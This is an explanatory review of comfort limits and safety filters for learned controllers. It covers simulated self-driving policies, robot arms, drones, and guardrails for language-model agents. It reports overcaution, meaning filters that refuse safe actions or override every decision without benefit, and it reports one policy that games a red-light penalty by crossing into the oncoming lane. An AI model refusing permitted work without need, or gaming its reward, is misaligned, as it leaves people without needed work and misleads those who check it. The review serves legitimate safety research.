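The simulator, PufferDrive, shows traffic from above, as rectangles moving over a map. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simulator runs 300,000 steps a second on a single graphics processor. The maps, starting positions and destinations come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large set of short traffic recordings that the self-driving company Waymo made in American cities.

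Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained their policies on 80,000 recorded scenes and tested them on 10,000 others. Each scene lasts 9.1 seconds, and a policy picks a new action every tenth of a second. The same policy drives every vehicle in the scene (*self-play*). A vehicle disappears once it arrives, collides or leaves the road. They trained each policy for two billion steps, or about six years of driving, and repeated the training three times to see how much the results varied.

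In the simulator's standard set-up, Classic, a policy chooses from a grid of 7 accelerations and 13 steering commands. One choice does not restrict the next, so a car can go from full throttle to full braking in a tenth of a second. Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide* gives the default acceleration range as −4 to 4 metres per second squared. That switch therefore produces a jerk of 80 metres per second cubed, sixteen times the limit on Uber's car in Tempe.

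Policies learn to exploit this freedom. Without limits, they exceeded even the looser comfort limits in far more than a quarter of their steps, and the worst jerk was about 46 times the permitted value. The harshest maneuvers mostly came just before sharp turns and narrow gaps. A policy that can swerve sharply at the last instant has no reason to slow down early, and it is still scored as safe because the car hit nothing.

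Some of these manoeuvres would be impossible on a real road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in the same simulator on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their simulated cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage until the researchers added a limit on tyre grip. A low collision rate in the original simulator is therefore partly due to physics that allows such manoeuvres.

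### The two comfort profiles

Rothenhäusler and colleagues took their limits from *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar* (Bae, Moon and colleagues, 2020). A profile consists of five numbers: the maximum acceleration, braking and sideways acceleration, and the maximum jerk in each of the two directions.

The NORMAL profile uses thresholds for seated passengers. The AGGRESSIVE profile uses the extremes observed in human drivers, which Bae and colleagues put at 5.08 metres per second squared for braking and 3.07 for speeding up. An even tighter profile, for public transport with standing passengers, served only as a reference.

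### Grid collapse

A program that enforces such a profile must recalculate the allowed commands at each step. If the jerk limit is 5 metres per second cubed and the car is braking at 1 metre per second squared, then a tenth of a second later it may brake at 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second squared.

Steering is harder because the same wheel angle produces much more sideways acceleration at high speed. This acceleration is v² tan δ / L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. If L is 2.7 metres and the sideways limit is 4 metres per second squared, the car may steer up to 23 degrees at 5 metres per second, 6 degrees at 10, and 1.5 degrees at 20.

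The simplest way to enforce the limit is to clip any larger command to the limit. Sisask and colleagues' policies chose among 13 steering angles: straight ahead, and 2, 5, 10, 19, 29 or 38 degrees to either side. If a program clipped those angles to the limits just given, 11 different commands would remain at 5 metres per second, seven at 10, and three at 20. At 20 metres per second, the car could steer only straight ahead or as far left or right as the limit allows.

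Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this *grid collapse*. At 20 metres per second, the comfort limit permits angles up to 1.5 degrees, but clipping removes every angle between zero and 1.5. A car that needs half a degree has to alternate between zero and 1.5 degrees. It can still make the strongest permitted swerve, but it loses fine control for tasks such as holding a lane or steering between parked cars. Sisask and colleagues had found a related problem with the simulator's default grid, which contained only sharp angles. Their cars struggled to stay in line with the road until the team replaced some of those angles with smaller ones.

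*Comfort by Construction* addresses this by spreading all the commands over the range allowed at that moment. The policy controls how fast the front wheels turn left or right. At each step, the program tries 17 turning rates and calculates which accelerations would keep the car within all its limits at each one. It then finds the largest rectangle of allowed combinations of turning rate and acceleration, and lays the 7-by-13 grid of commands over it. The outermost commands sit on the rectangle's edges, and the middle one repeats the previous action if the limits permit. Because the same command can now produce different actions at different moments, the policy also receives the rectangle's edges and its own last action as inputs.

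A rectangle cannot include every allowed combination of braking and steering. A car that brakes harder is allowed to turn its wheels slightly further, because its sideways acceleration falls with its speed, and some of these combinations lie outside the rectangle. Drivers often brake and swerve together to avoid a crash, so the adaptive grid may also remove a little emergency capability.

### What the limits cost

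Rothenhäusler and colleagues compared the adaptive and clipped versions with policies that had no comfort limits. They also tested policies that choose a jerk instead of an acceleration, either from the simulator's grid or from one restricted to comfortable values. The table gives the percentage of vehicles with each outcome. The last column is the remainder, which should be vehicles still on the road when the scene ended.

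| Limits | Policy | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road | Still driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Classic, steering rate | 98.74 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| None | Classic, steering angle | 98.79 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| None | Jerk | 97.68 | 1.16 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| AGGRESSIVE | Jerk, restricted grid | 96.39 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| AGGRESSIVE | Clipped | 96.77 | 1.68 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
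| AGGRESSIVE | Adaptive | 96.89 | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| NORMAL | Jerk, restricted grid | 92.32 | 2.39 | 1.27 | 4.02 |
| NORMAL | Clipped | 92.51 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 4.15 |
| NORMAL | Adaptive | 92.73 | 2.27 | 1.15 | 3.85 |

The paper's abstract reports comfort violations below 1 per cent for the adaptive policy, while its conclusion reports them below 0.01 per cent. The largest overshoot in any policy with enforced limits was 0.26 per cent of the jerk limit.

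Under the AGGRESSIVE profile, enforcing the limits raised the number of collisions from 48 to 165 out of 10,000 vehicles, and the number of vehicles leaving the road from 25 to 71. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that the limits reduce performance only slightly, because the share of cars reaching their destinations fell by less than two percentage points. But nearly nine-tenths of that drop came from vehicles that crashed or left the road.

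Replacing the AGGRESSIVE profile with the NORMAL one lowered arrivals by another four percentage points and raised collisions to 227 in 10,000. Three-quarters of the extra failures were vehicles that had not collided but had not arrived after nine seconds, as one would expect of gentler cars. Going from no limits to the AGGRESSIVE profile barely reduced arrivals, but it added nearly twice as many collisions as going from AGGRESSIVE to NORMAL.

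Grid collapse mattered much less than the limits themselves. Under the AGGRESSIVE profile, the adaptive policy's collision rate was 0.03 points lower than the clipped policy's, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Its rate of leaving the road was 0.09 points lower. Under the NORMAL profile, the clipped policy had fewer collisions. The adaptive policy's clearest advantage was in a hand-built slalom, where it reached all its goals smoothly while the restricted jerk policy strayed from its route.

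Lost emergency manoeuvres are only one possible reason for the extra collisions. Cars with limits may also be harder to learn to drive, and every policy had the same amount of training. The unrestricted jerk policy had more than twice as many collisions as Classic. Rothenhäusler and colleagues attribute this partly to the longer chain from command to movement. Some of the evasions that kept Classic's collision rate low would have been impossible with real tyres. A policy limited only by what a real car can do would be a fairer baseline, and comfort limits might add fewer collisions relative to it.

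### Whether the looser profile keeps emergency manoeuvres

Rothenhäusler and colleagues anticipate the worry that their limits remove emergency manoeuvres. They reply that the AGGRESSIVE profile keeps the full range a human driver would use, that a designer who wants a wider range can choose a looser profile, and that the limits rarely restrict driving in practice.

The first claim is true only of ordinary human driving. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 39 metres to stop if it brakes at 5.08 metres per second squared. The Volvo in Tempe could brake at 9.0 metres per second squared, which would stop it from the same speed in 22 metres. Bae and colleagues describe an "extremely aggressive" class beyond the aggressive one, and they exclude emergency braking when they put normal jerk below 2 metres per second cubed.

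The experiment was also unlikely to show how much harm comes from losing hard braking. If it used the simulator's default grid, even the policies without limits could brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. In that case, the AGGRESSIVE profile did not reduce their braking strength, and the extra collisions must have come from its other limits or from slower learning. A comparison with a car that can brake at 9 metres per second squared might show greater harm.

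A looser profile makes every journey less comfortable. The adaptive policy spent about 74 per cent of its driving time accelerating or braking harder than the NORMAL profile allows. It was rewarded mainly for arriving safely, so it had little incentive to drive gently. The tighter profile would give passengers a gentler ride but a higher risk of collision.

One fixed profile therefore suits normal driving or emergencies, but not both. The program recalculates the allowed range ten times a second, so it could widen the range when the car is at risk of a collision. As tested, it checks only comfort, whereas a safety filter would check whether the car can still avoid a crash.

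Comfort research cannot show how wide the emergency range should be. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) exposed 23 people in a moving simulator to peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 metres per second squared. Such experiments measure how unpleasant a motion feels in ordinary travel, but passengers might accept a much harsher one to avoid a crash.

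### How few emergencies the tests contain

Each simulated scene starts with vehicles where real ones were, and the policy must reach a place that the real vehicle reached. Ordinary driving was therefore enough to get through nearly every scene safely. The policies create most of the emergencies in the test themselves, by driving too fast or too close.

The recordings also understate how abruptly vehicles brake. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared the recordings with helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix and found too few short gaps and sudden decelerations in the Waymo data. This is partly because Waymo smooths each vehicle's path using later frames as well as earlier ones, which can blur hard braking for a hazard. Five of the 38 stops filmed in Phoenix were very unlikely, judged by the Waymo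 data.

The two sets of recordings come from different years and partly different cities, so smoothing may not explain the whole difference. Smoothing matters less in the simulator, where the policies replace the recorded movements with their own, than it does to a designer who uses the recordings to decide how often a car needs to brake hard.

Self-play also makes the traffic easier, because when every car obeys the same comfort limits, none brakes harder than the car behind it can. On a real road, the driver ahead may brake at 9 metres per second squared. A car that follows at 20 metres per second and can brake at only 5.08 then needs a gap of 17 metres, even if it reacts instantly. With equal brakes, the gap could be almost nothing.

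Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how surrounding traffic affects collision rates. In the same simulator, policies trained by self-play alone collided in 1.0 per cent of cases among copies of themselves and in 2.7 per cent among replayed human drivers. Replayed vehicles cannot react, and some drove into the test car from behind, but the policies were at fault in 2.1 per cent of cases. Collision rates like those in the table may therefore understate the rates on roads shared with people.

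A policy in PufferDrive also receives the exact position and speed of every vehicle it can see, so it never mistakes a pedestrian for a stationary object or brakes for a plastic bag. The tests can estimate how much a comfort limit harms the driving of a policy with perfect sight, but not how many needless hard stops the limit would prevent. Preventing those stops was Uber's reason for restraint.

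### Hard limits and penalties

A designer can leave harsh actions available and penalise them during training instead of forbidding them. Gigaflow, a self-play system with more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, works this way. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adopts Gigaflow's controls and describes its penalties for harsh acceleration and jerk, which vary in size between simulated drivers. The controls favour safety over comfort by letting a car change its acceleration at up to 15 metres per second cubed towards braking but only 4 towards speeding up.

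The sizes of the penalties determine what a policy does in an emergency. Sisask and colleagues penalise a policy by up to 0.01 for each tenth of a second in which acceleration exceeds 3 metres per second squared. The penalty for a collision is C(1 + 0.1v), where C varies between 0 and 1 and v is the speed. From 20 metres per second, one of their cars can brake at 2.67 metres per second squared without penalty and stop in 75 metres, or brake at 4 and stop in 50. The harder stop takes five seconds, so its total penalty is at most 0.5.

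If C is 1, the penalty for a collision at full speed is 3, so the policy should brake hard. If C is 0.1, the collision penalty is 0.3, which is less than the penalty for braking hard, so the policy does better by hitting the obstacle. Sisask and colleagues deliberately vary C to fill the simulated roads with both careful and reckless drivers, and set it to its maximum for testing. A manufacturer that chose its penalties badly could produce a reckless driver by accident.

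Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, discuss a similar mistake, in which a car stuck behind an obstacle may drive into it because the penalties for standing still eventually add up to more than the collision penalty. They rank the objectives and give comfort the lowest weight. Their collision penalty doubles between a standstill and top speed, so a policy has a reason to slow down even when it cannot avoid the crash. Their complete reward cut collisions at simulated junctions by 21 per cent on average compared with other rewards. Its main novelty was a penalty for risky positions, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ranking comfort last.

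Rothenhäusler and colleagues object that under a penalty, the best policy still breaks the comfort limit whenever the benefit of an evasive manoeuvre outweighs the penalty. In an emergency, this is an advantage over a hard limit, which keeps the car within the chosen profile even when the alternative is a crash. With a penalty, the car can exceed the profile to avoid the crash, provided that the designer has set the penalties correctly and the policy has learned them well.

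Both conditions are hard to meet. A policy may find a way around a penalty. Sisask and colleagues' policy crossed into the oncoming lane to avoid the line that registers a red-light violation. Comfort penalties may also make a policy depend more on the traffic it trained with. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compared a simple reward with one that added terms for comfort and lane-keeping. Policies' at-fault collision rates differed between self-play and rule-based traffic, and the difference was larger with the added terms. The comparison did not separate the effect of comfort terms from that of the other additions.

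De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, point out that penalties become harder to balance as the number of constraints grows. They instead have the policy choose from a set of ready-made motorway manoeuvres with built-in comfort and safety limits. Their most flexible version outperformed policies that controlled the car directly. The car is predictable because it never does anything outside the set, but it can make an emergency manoeuvre only if the designers included one.

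Rothenhäusler and colleagues regard hard limits and penalties as complementary, with hard limits ruling out unacceptable actions and penalties shaping how the car drives within those limits. To keep emergency actions available, a designer could set the hard limits near the car's physical limits and use penalties to keep everyday driving gentle.

### The last comfortable moment to act

A designer who prefers hard comfort limits in everyday driving needs to know when to lift them. Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, calculate the last moment at which a driver can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by braking or steering comfortably. After that, the car is in the *critical zone*. They developed the method for driver-assistance systems, which irritate drivers by intervening while the driver can still avoid a collision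 comfortably.

In their example, a car travels at 90 kilometres an hour behind a cyclist at 20. They count braking as comfortable up to 5 metres per second squared with a jerk of 10 metres per second cubed, and steering as comfortable up to a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared with a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed. According to the stopping formula for a jerk-limited car, applied to the closing speed, comfortable braking has to begin 42.6 metres from the cyclist. Comfortable steering can begin as late as 35.7 metres away if the car must move 3.7 metres sideways to pass, and 26.3 metres away if it must move 1.5.

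Braking harder lets the car start braking later. With a deceleration limit of 9 metres per second squared and a jerk of 20, it can start 25.3 metres away and still avoid the cyclist. If the car has to move 3.7 metres sideways to pass, then for about 10 metres of the approach, or half a second, only uncomfortable braking will prevent a collision. If it has to move only 1.5 metres, comfortable steering works almost as late as hard braking does, and the comfort limit means the car must act about one metre earlier.

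These steering distances are optimistic. The calculated manoeuvre ends as soon as the car's front corner clears the cyclist. At that point, the car is still turning towards the next lane and needs free space to straighten up. The calculation also assumes that the cyclist keeps a steady speed and line.

The result also depends on the model of the car. Kovaceva and colleagues compared a detailed model with a simpler one that, like PufferDrive's, ignores tyre slip. At 90 kilometres an hour, the two models' estimates of when steering had to begin differed by up to 0.27 seconds, or about 5 metres at the closing speed in the example. An even simpler model, which ignores the current steering angle, was wrong by 1.35 seconds when the wheels were already turned by 2 degrees. Kovaceva and colleagues consider an error of more than 0.2 seconds large enough to decide whether a crash happens. A system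 that lifts its comfort limits at a calculated boundary should therefore lift them early enough to allow for an error of that size.

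## Tests of over-cautious safety filters and their fallback actions

A system that relaxes its limits near a boundary has to identify which manoeuvres would still work beyond it. Most safety filters check only one, the fallback policy, so they reject any action that leads to a state from which that policy can't keep the agent safe, even if a different manoeuvre could. A weak fallback therefore makes the filter overly cautious, even without an explicit rule against the actions it rejects.

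The car in the earlier steering example, travelling at 30 metres per second, needed 64 metres to stop but only 35 to steer round an obstacle. Suppose a van has broken down in its lane, the next lane is empty, and the car's driving policy plans to start changing lanes 50 metres before the van. The plan is safe, but if the fallback can only brake, the filter takes control 64 metres from the van and brings the car to a stop behind it. A filter whose fallback can steer as well as brake lets the policy change lanes as planned.

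A steering fallback requires more checks. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) considers how to find a safe following distance for a car that may swerve into a free lane or onto the shoulder. The distance has to be safe whether the vehicle ahead brakes or swerves. The analysis assumes that no vehicle does both at the same time.

### When the filter switches to the fallback

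The timing of the switch to the fallback also affects which actions a filter permits. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the backup set method with two other filters that simulate a fallback. Model predictive shielding simulates the agent's own policy for one short interval, followed by the fallback. If the simulated path stays safe and ends somewhere the fallback can keep the agent indefinitely, the filter permits the agent's proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Gatekeeper runs the same simulation for many switching times and picks the latest one that meets both conditions.

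Model predictive shielding and Gatekeeper behave differently when a car has to cross a railway line. Suppose the car's fallback is to brake to a halt, and halting on the tracks counts as a failure. As the car approaches, it reaches a point where braking one interval later would leave it on the tracks. Model predictive shielding stops the car there every time, so the car never crosses. Gatekeeper can find that the car could drive on for a second or two and halt on the far side, so it lets the car cross. A database agent that moves records between two tables has the same problem if its fallback is to stop writing, because stopping halfway may leave both tables incomplete.

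Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the agent act without interference in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. Gatekeeper still requires the fallback to work in the end, and it has to predict the agent's behaviour over a longer period than model predictive shielding does.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tests a safety filter on Hopper, a simulated robot that earns points for staying upright and for moving forwards. The fallback was a simple controller that steadies the robot around one balanced posture. It was so limited that the filter overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot never fell, but its score of exactly 1,000 came entirely from staying upright for 1,000 steps, with nothing gained from moving forwards. Goodall and Belardinelli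 conclude that their method's performance depends critically on the quality of the fallback and on the size of the region where it provably works.

The Hopper result is of little use for estimating how much a weak fallback reduces performance, because a policy trained without a filter averaged only 1,005 points and sometimes fell. The gap between filtered and unfiltered agents was much wider in another task from the same study, in which a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed. Three filtered agents scored between 31 and 65 points and stayed safe. Two unfiltered agents scored 152 and 171, with safety rates of 98 and 81 per cent. The agents also used different learning methods, so the fallback may account for only part of the gap.

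### Responding to a rejected action

The policy that a filter simulates in its check need not be the one that the agent carries out after a rejection.

In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) still used a simple fallback to check whether an action was safe, but changed what happens when an action fails the check. Ordinary shielding halts an agent that is heading for an obstacle. Their planner instead searches five steps ahead for the actions that make the most progress, so it can steer the agent round the obstacle. The simple fallback must still work at every step of the plan, and it takes over if the planner finds no such plan.

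The comparison between ordinary shielding and the planner version covered eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles. In the hardest, the agent had to pass through openings in two thick, rotating walls. With one type of vehicle, ordinary shielding intervened 240 times per episode on this task, compared with 24 times for the planner version. The ordinary shield kept pushing the agent back outside the first wall, and in most training runs the agent never got through. With the planner, the policy learned from the recovery actions how to pass through the openings.

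Banerjee and colleagues give overall averages of 124.1 interventions per episode for ordinary shielding and 24.7 for their method, but the eight results in their table average about 90 and 21, which fits the 76 per cent reduction they report elsewhere. The improvement is large with either pair of averages, but it comes from a better response and better training rather than a larger certified set. The planner still could not use a swerve that passed through states from which the simple fallback would fail. Planning also took 0.4 seconds per step, in which a car on a motorway would travel 12 metres, and required an exact model of the surroundings.

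### Four responses in battery recycling

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares four responses to a rejected movement, using the same safety check for each. In the simulation, a learned policy controls a robot arm that carries an object past a battery with two exposed terminals. A conductive object that bridges both terminals would short-circuit the battery. The filter predicts the object's path over the next three steps and rejects any movement that would bring the object too close.

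The table gives results for three versions of the closeness rule, with 192 episodes for each combination of rule and response. An episode counts as hazardous if the object comes within 20 millimetres of both terminals.

| Response | What the arm does after a rejection | Tasks completed | Hazardous episodes | Steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Follows the policy throughout | 45% | 27% | None |
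| Hold | Cancels the commanded movement | 14–15% | 4–5% | 21–22% |
| Retreat | Moves in the direction that gains the most clearance | 43–44% | 2% | 2% |
| Sampled search | Tries a list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the command | 39–52% | 16–36% | 3–4% |
| Projection | Makes a small correction that keeps enough clearance | 44–47% | 11–16% | 2% |

Retreating removed most of the hazard and barely reduced the number of completed tasks. With holding, the agent completed only a third as many tasks and was no safer. After a hold, the policy's input is nearly the same, so it probably outputs the same movement again, which would explain why the filter rejected a fifth of all steps.

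Projection resembles the quadratic programs described earlier, which choose the permitted action closest to the agent's own. Cao and colleagues argue that these small corrections keep the object near the edge of the forbidden region, where it repeatedly risks crossing. When they let projection reduce the object's clearance faster, hazardous episodes rose from 11 to 18 per cent under one of the rules. Under another rule, sampled search led to more hazardous episodes than using no filter.

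The scoring may exaggerate the difference, however. One rule kept the object 10 millimetres from each terminal, but an episode counted as hazardous if the object came within 20 millimetres of both, so an episode could satisfy the filter's rules and still count as hazardous. In a later test with randomly placed batteries, one rule used a wider margin of 30 millimetres for closeness to both terminals. Hazardous episodes fell from 11.5 per cent without a filter to 2.6 per cent with sampled search and 0.5 per cent with retreat. Retreat was still the safest response, but the wider margin seems to have removed most of the disadvantage of staying close to the policy's command.

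Retreat also depends on accurate measurements. When the filter's estimate of the object's size had a typical error of 10 millimetres, the share of hazardous episodes under one rule rose from 1.6 to 12 per cent.

### A ladder of fallbacks

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) proposes four responses for a robot to try in turn when its filter has rejected every available action. The robot first stops, then reverses to the last state in which it had a permitted action, then searches a larger set of actions, and finally asks a person to take over by remote control.

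Zhong and colleagues tested the complete system only in simulation, on robot arm tasks, with 600 episodes for each version. It completed 62 per cent of tasks and collided in 3 per cent of episodes. A version with the same filter, but without a learned model to rank the permitted actions, completed 55 per cent and collided in 4 per cent. Both versions included fallbacks, so this comparison measures the benefit of the ranking. The benefit of the fallback ladder has not been shown, because the study did not compare its four steps separately or test it against a plain stop.

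Their filter accepts an action only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. The steps after the stop may help a robot that is stuck, but they don't let the filter accept any more actions. To accept more, the filter would have to allow an action whenever any of several fallbacks would work, as in the earlier example of a car that can either brake or steer.

### Filters that cannot see the danger clearly

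A filter also rejects safe actions when it can't distinguish them from dangerous ones. Some robots plan with a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images and other measurements into a list of numbers, called a *latent*, and predicts how those numbers will change. If the compression discards information about an obstacle, a filter that receives only the latent gives the same output whether the path is clear or blocked.

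Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this effect by sorting recorded actions into cells of similar latents and actions. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous action. Suppose one cell holds 60 safe actions, and another holds 40 safe and 5 dangerous ones. The overlap is 40 per cent, and a filter that makes a single decision for each cell can reject the 5 dangerous actions only by also rejecting the 40 safe ones. Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can reject if it accepts no dangerous action in the data.

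In a simulated test, a ball had to reach a goal in a U-shaped maze with a block in one of seven places. Sensors gave the ball's position and speed, but the block appeared only in the camera images. The fallback was to brake. Each filter was set to accept about 2 per cent of dangerous actions. The test compared filters using three different sources of information with a filter that knew the full state.

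| What the filter sees | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| The latent of a world model also trained to predict danger | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| The latent of a separate network trained only on danger | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 7% |
| The full state, including the block's position | Not given | 26% | 74% | 3% |
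| No filter | None | None | 72% | 48% |

The overlap depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. With twice as many groups of latents, it fell to about 85 per cent for the ordinary world model and 37 per cent for the separate network, so the comparison between designs is more informative than any single figure.

Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the ordinary latent refused the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes in the other 116. The missing information therefore made the filter too cautious in some cases and too permissive in others. Overall, it accepted only about 2 per cent of dangerous actions, but it accepted 15 per cent of those in which the block was the danger.

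All the filters fell back on the same brake, so the brake cannot explain why one reached 39 per cent of goals and another 74 per cent. Most of that difference probably comes from information missing from the latent. How well each filter was trained also matters, since the filter with the full state refused more safe actions than the one with the separate network.

The study does not measure how much of the filter's caution comes from using braking as the fallback. It counts an action as dangerous if the ball hits something during the action or while braking afterwards. If the ball could have steered clear but not stopped in time, refusing the action counts as correct. Measuring the brake's contribution would require comparing the states from which the ball can brake safely with all the states from which it can avoid a collision by any means (its viability kernel). The filter with the full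 state left the ball stranded in 22 per cent of the episodes in which it could have reached the goal. Without a filter, 28 per cent of those episodes ended in contact, so many of the stops probably replaced crashes. A fallback that could steer might have turned some of those stops into successes.

### Learning how strong the disturbances are

Worst-case assumptions can make a filter over-cautious even when it has good data on its surroundings. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a small drone through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory, where air from its rotors bounced off the walls and disturbed its flight. Their filter calculated every position the drone might reach under disturbances within assumed bounds. It rejected an action if the drone might hit a wall or be unable to return to its current state.

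Flight tests compared fixed worst-case bounds on disturbances with bounds that a simple statistical model kept updating from recent disturbances. Over five flights with each version, the filter judged an average of 25 per cent of actions in the canyon safe with the fixed bounds and 63 per cent with the updated ones. Both versions used the same fallback controller, so the increase came entirely from better estimates of the disturbances.

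These percentages describe the filter's decisions, and narrower bounds make a filter accept more actions whether or not those actions are safe. Five flights are too few to show how often the learned bounds would be wrong. Hadjiloizou and colleagues note that the method does not cover abrupt disturbances, such as a person pushing the drone in flight.

### Overriding every decision without preventing collisions

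Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, studied a safety filter that intervened constantly with almost no benefit. They simulated about 65 small unmanned aircraft per run on crossing and merging delivery routes. Each second, a learned policy selected whether each aircraft should slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The simulation included satellite positioning errors, chosen to hide danger, that could shift an aircraft's apparent position by up to 60 metres along each axis. Two aircraft coming within 100 metres of each other counted as a near-collision.

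The filter computed the most dangerous arrangement of traffic consistent with the measurements. It then used a barrier function, based on distance and closing speed, to check the state that each of the three actions would lead to one second later. If the policy's choice failed the check, the filter substituted the nearest action that passed. One setting controlled the size of the assumed positioning errors.

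At the most cautious setting, the filter overrode up to 100 per cent of decisions when the satellite signal was good. At every setting of assumed error, the number of near-collisions was statistically indistinguishable from the number without the filter.

At least one action almost always passed the check, so a shortage of permitted actions was not the cause. Zongo and Wei explain that the policy had learned to resolve encounters through a sequence of speed changes, while the filter checked only one second ahead. The filter disrupted these sequences by overriding single steps. When they gave closing speed more weight, the filter reacted to harmless encounters that the policy would have resolved itself. At the highest weight, the aircraft did worse than with no filter.

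An action that passes this check may still be unsafe in the long run, as with the car's one-step check in the first section. The results are therefore good evidence that the filter had alternatives, but weaker evidence that those alternatives would have prevented the near-collisions.

Zongo and Wei also tried giving the policy the worst-case traffic picture as its input and letting it choose freely. Averaged over different levels of signal error, near-collisions fell from 0.24 per run to 0.02. With a perfect signal, however, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08, because the policy reacted to dangers that did not exist. Assuming the worst about traffic was therefore useful when the policy could respond with any of its actions. These results do not rule out all filters that replace actions, because the one tested used a hand-made barrier function, added after training, and had only three actions to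 choose from. A filter on actions can also provide a formal guarantee that does not depend on the policy, which corrected inputs cannot.

### Choosing a fallback when stopping is unsafe

The battery experiment is the best evidence here on how to respond to a rejected action, because only the response changed. It favours moving away from the danger over freezing or making the smallest possible correction. But the arm had free space to retreat into and nothing approaching from behind, and a car in traffic may have neither advantage. The evidence that a better fallback would permit more actions is less direct. It comes from the mathematics and from cases such as Hopper, because none of these experiments compared a fallback that could only stop with one that could also steer while keeping everything else the same.

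Stopping was also a safe outcome in most of the tasks. The ball could rest in its maze and the arm could hold still, so an over-cautious filter mainly left work unfinished. The small aircraft had to keep flying at 7.5 metres per second or more, and overriding the policy helped least in that task. Only the canyon flights used a real machine, and they did not compare fallbacks.

A designer should therefore test a fallback in states where standing still is dangerous, and count both the safe actions the filter refuses and the failures that still occur. Such states also arise in software, where a fault may keep spreading after an agent stops. Yet many guardrails for language-model agents can only refuse the action or end the task, which is equivalent to standing still.

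## Tests on language-model agents whose only fallback is to refuse or stop

A *guardrail* is a program that checks a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. Blocking is enough when someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, because not answering causes no harm. But an agent that controls a car or a database may already be heading for trouble, and blocking its next action won't change that. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) applied safety filters to this problem. They trained a small language model to steer other agents out of danger instead of refusing.

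The terms from control theory carry over with a few changes. The agent sees the state only through text, such as the code of a web page or a written description of a road. Its actions are also text, which another program converts into a click, a purchase or a turn of the steering wheel. Pandya and colleagues define the failure set by outcomes rather than words. For example, a shopping agent might fail when the user's bank balance drops below the monthly cost of living.

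If a guardrail can only refuse, its fallback policy is to do nothing, so it protects the agent only in states where doing nothing never leads to failure. In the earlier database example, refusing is safe in the Steady and Locked states, but in the Corrupting state, refusing a rollback lets the nightly backup replace the last good copy with a faulty one.

### The safety value

Pandya and colleagues' guardrail estimates how well the agent could still do if it cared only about safety. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from state s to failure, which is negative once the agent has failed. The *safety value* of a state is

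V = the maximum, over all policies, of the lowest ℓ that the agent will ever reach

If V is zero or more, some policy keeps the agent out of the failure set, so the state is in the viability kernel. If V is negative, no policy can keep the agent out, so the state is doomed.

Suppose a shopping agent has a budget of $50 and a cart with items costing $30, $25, $20, $15, $12 and $8, or $110 in all. It can remove three items before an automatic checkout, and only the total at checkout counts. Removing the three most expensive items leaves $35, which is $15 under budget, so the safety value is 15. If the agent first removes the $8 item, the lowest total it can reach is $47, and the value falls to 3. If it then removes the $12 item, the lowest total it can reach is $60, and the value falls to −10. The agent can no longer meet the budget, even though each removal brought the total closer to it.

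The guardrail gives each possible action a score, Q, which is the lower of ℓ in the next state and that state's safety value. If the agent's proposed action has a positive score, the guardrail lets it through. Otherwise, it replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest score. One function therefore acts as both the monitor and the fallback policy.

Pandya and colleagues trained this function by trial and error in simulators, starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. A language model assigns a number to every possible next word or word fragment, and the researchers used those numbers as estimates of Q. After each action, the simulator returned the new distance to failure, and training moved the estimate towards the lower of that distance and the best estimate for the next state. Training for the driving task took 66 hours on one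 graphics processor. The guardrail does not need access to the agent's inner workings, so one guardrail can protect several agents.

### A car that cannot brake

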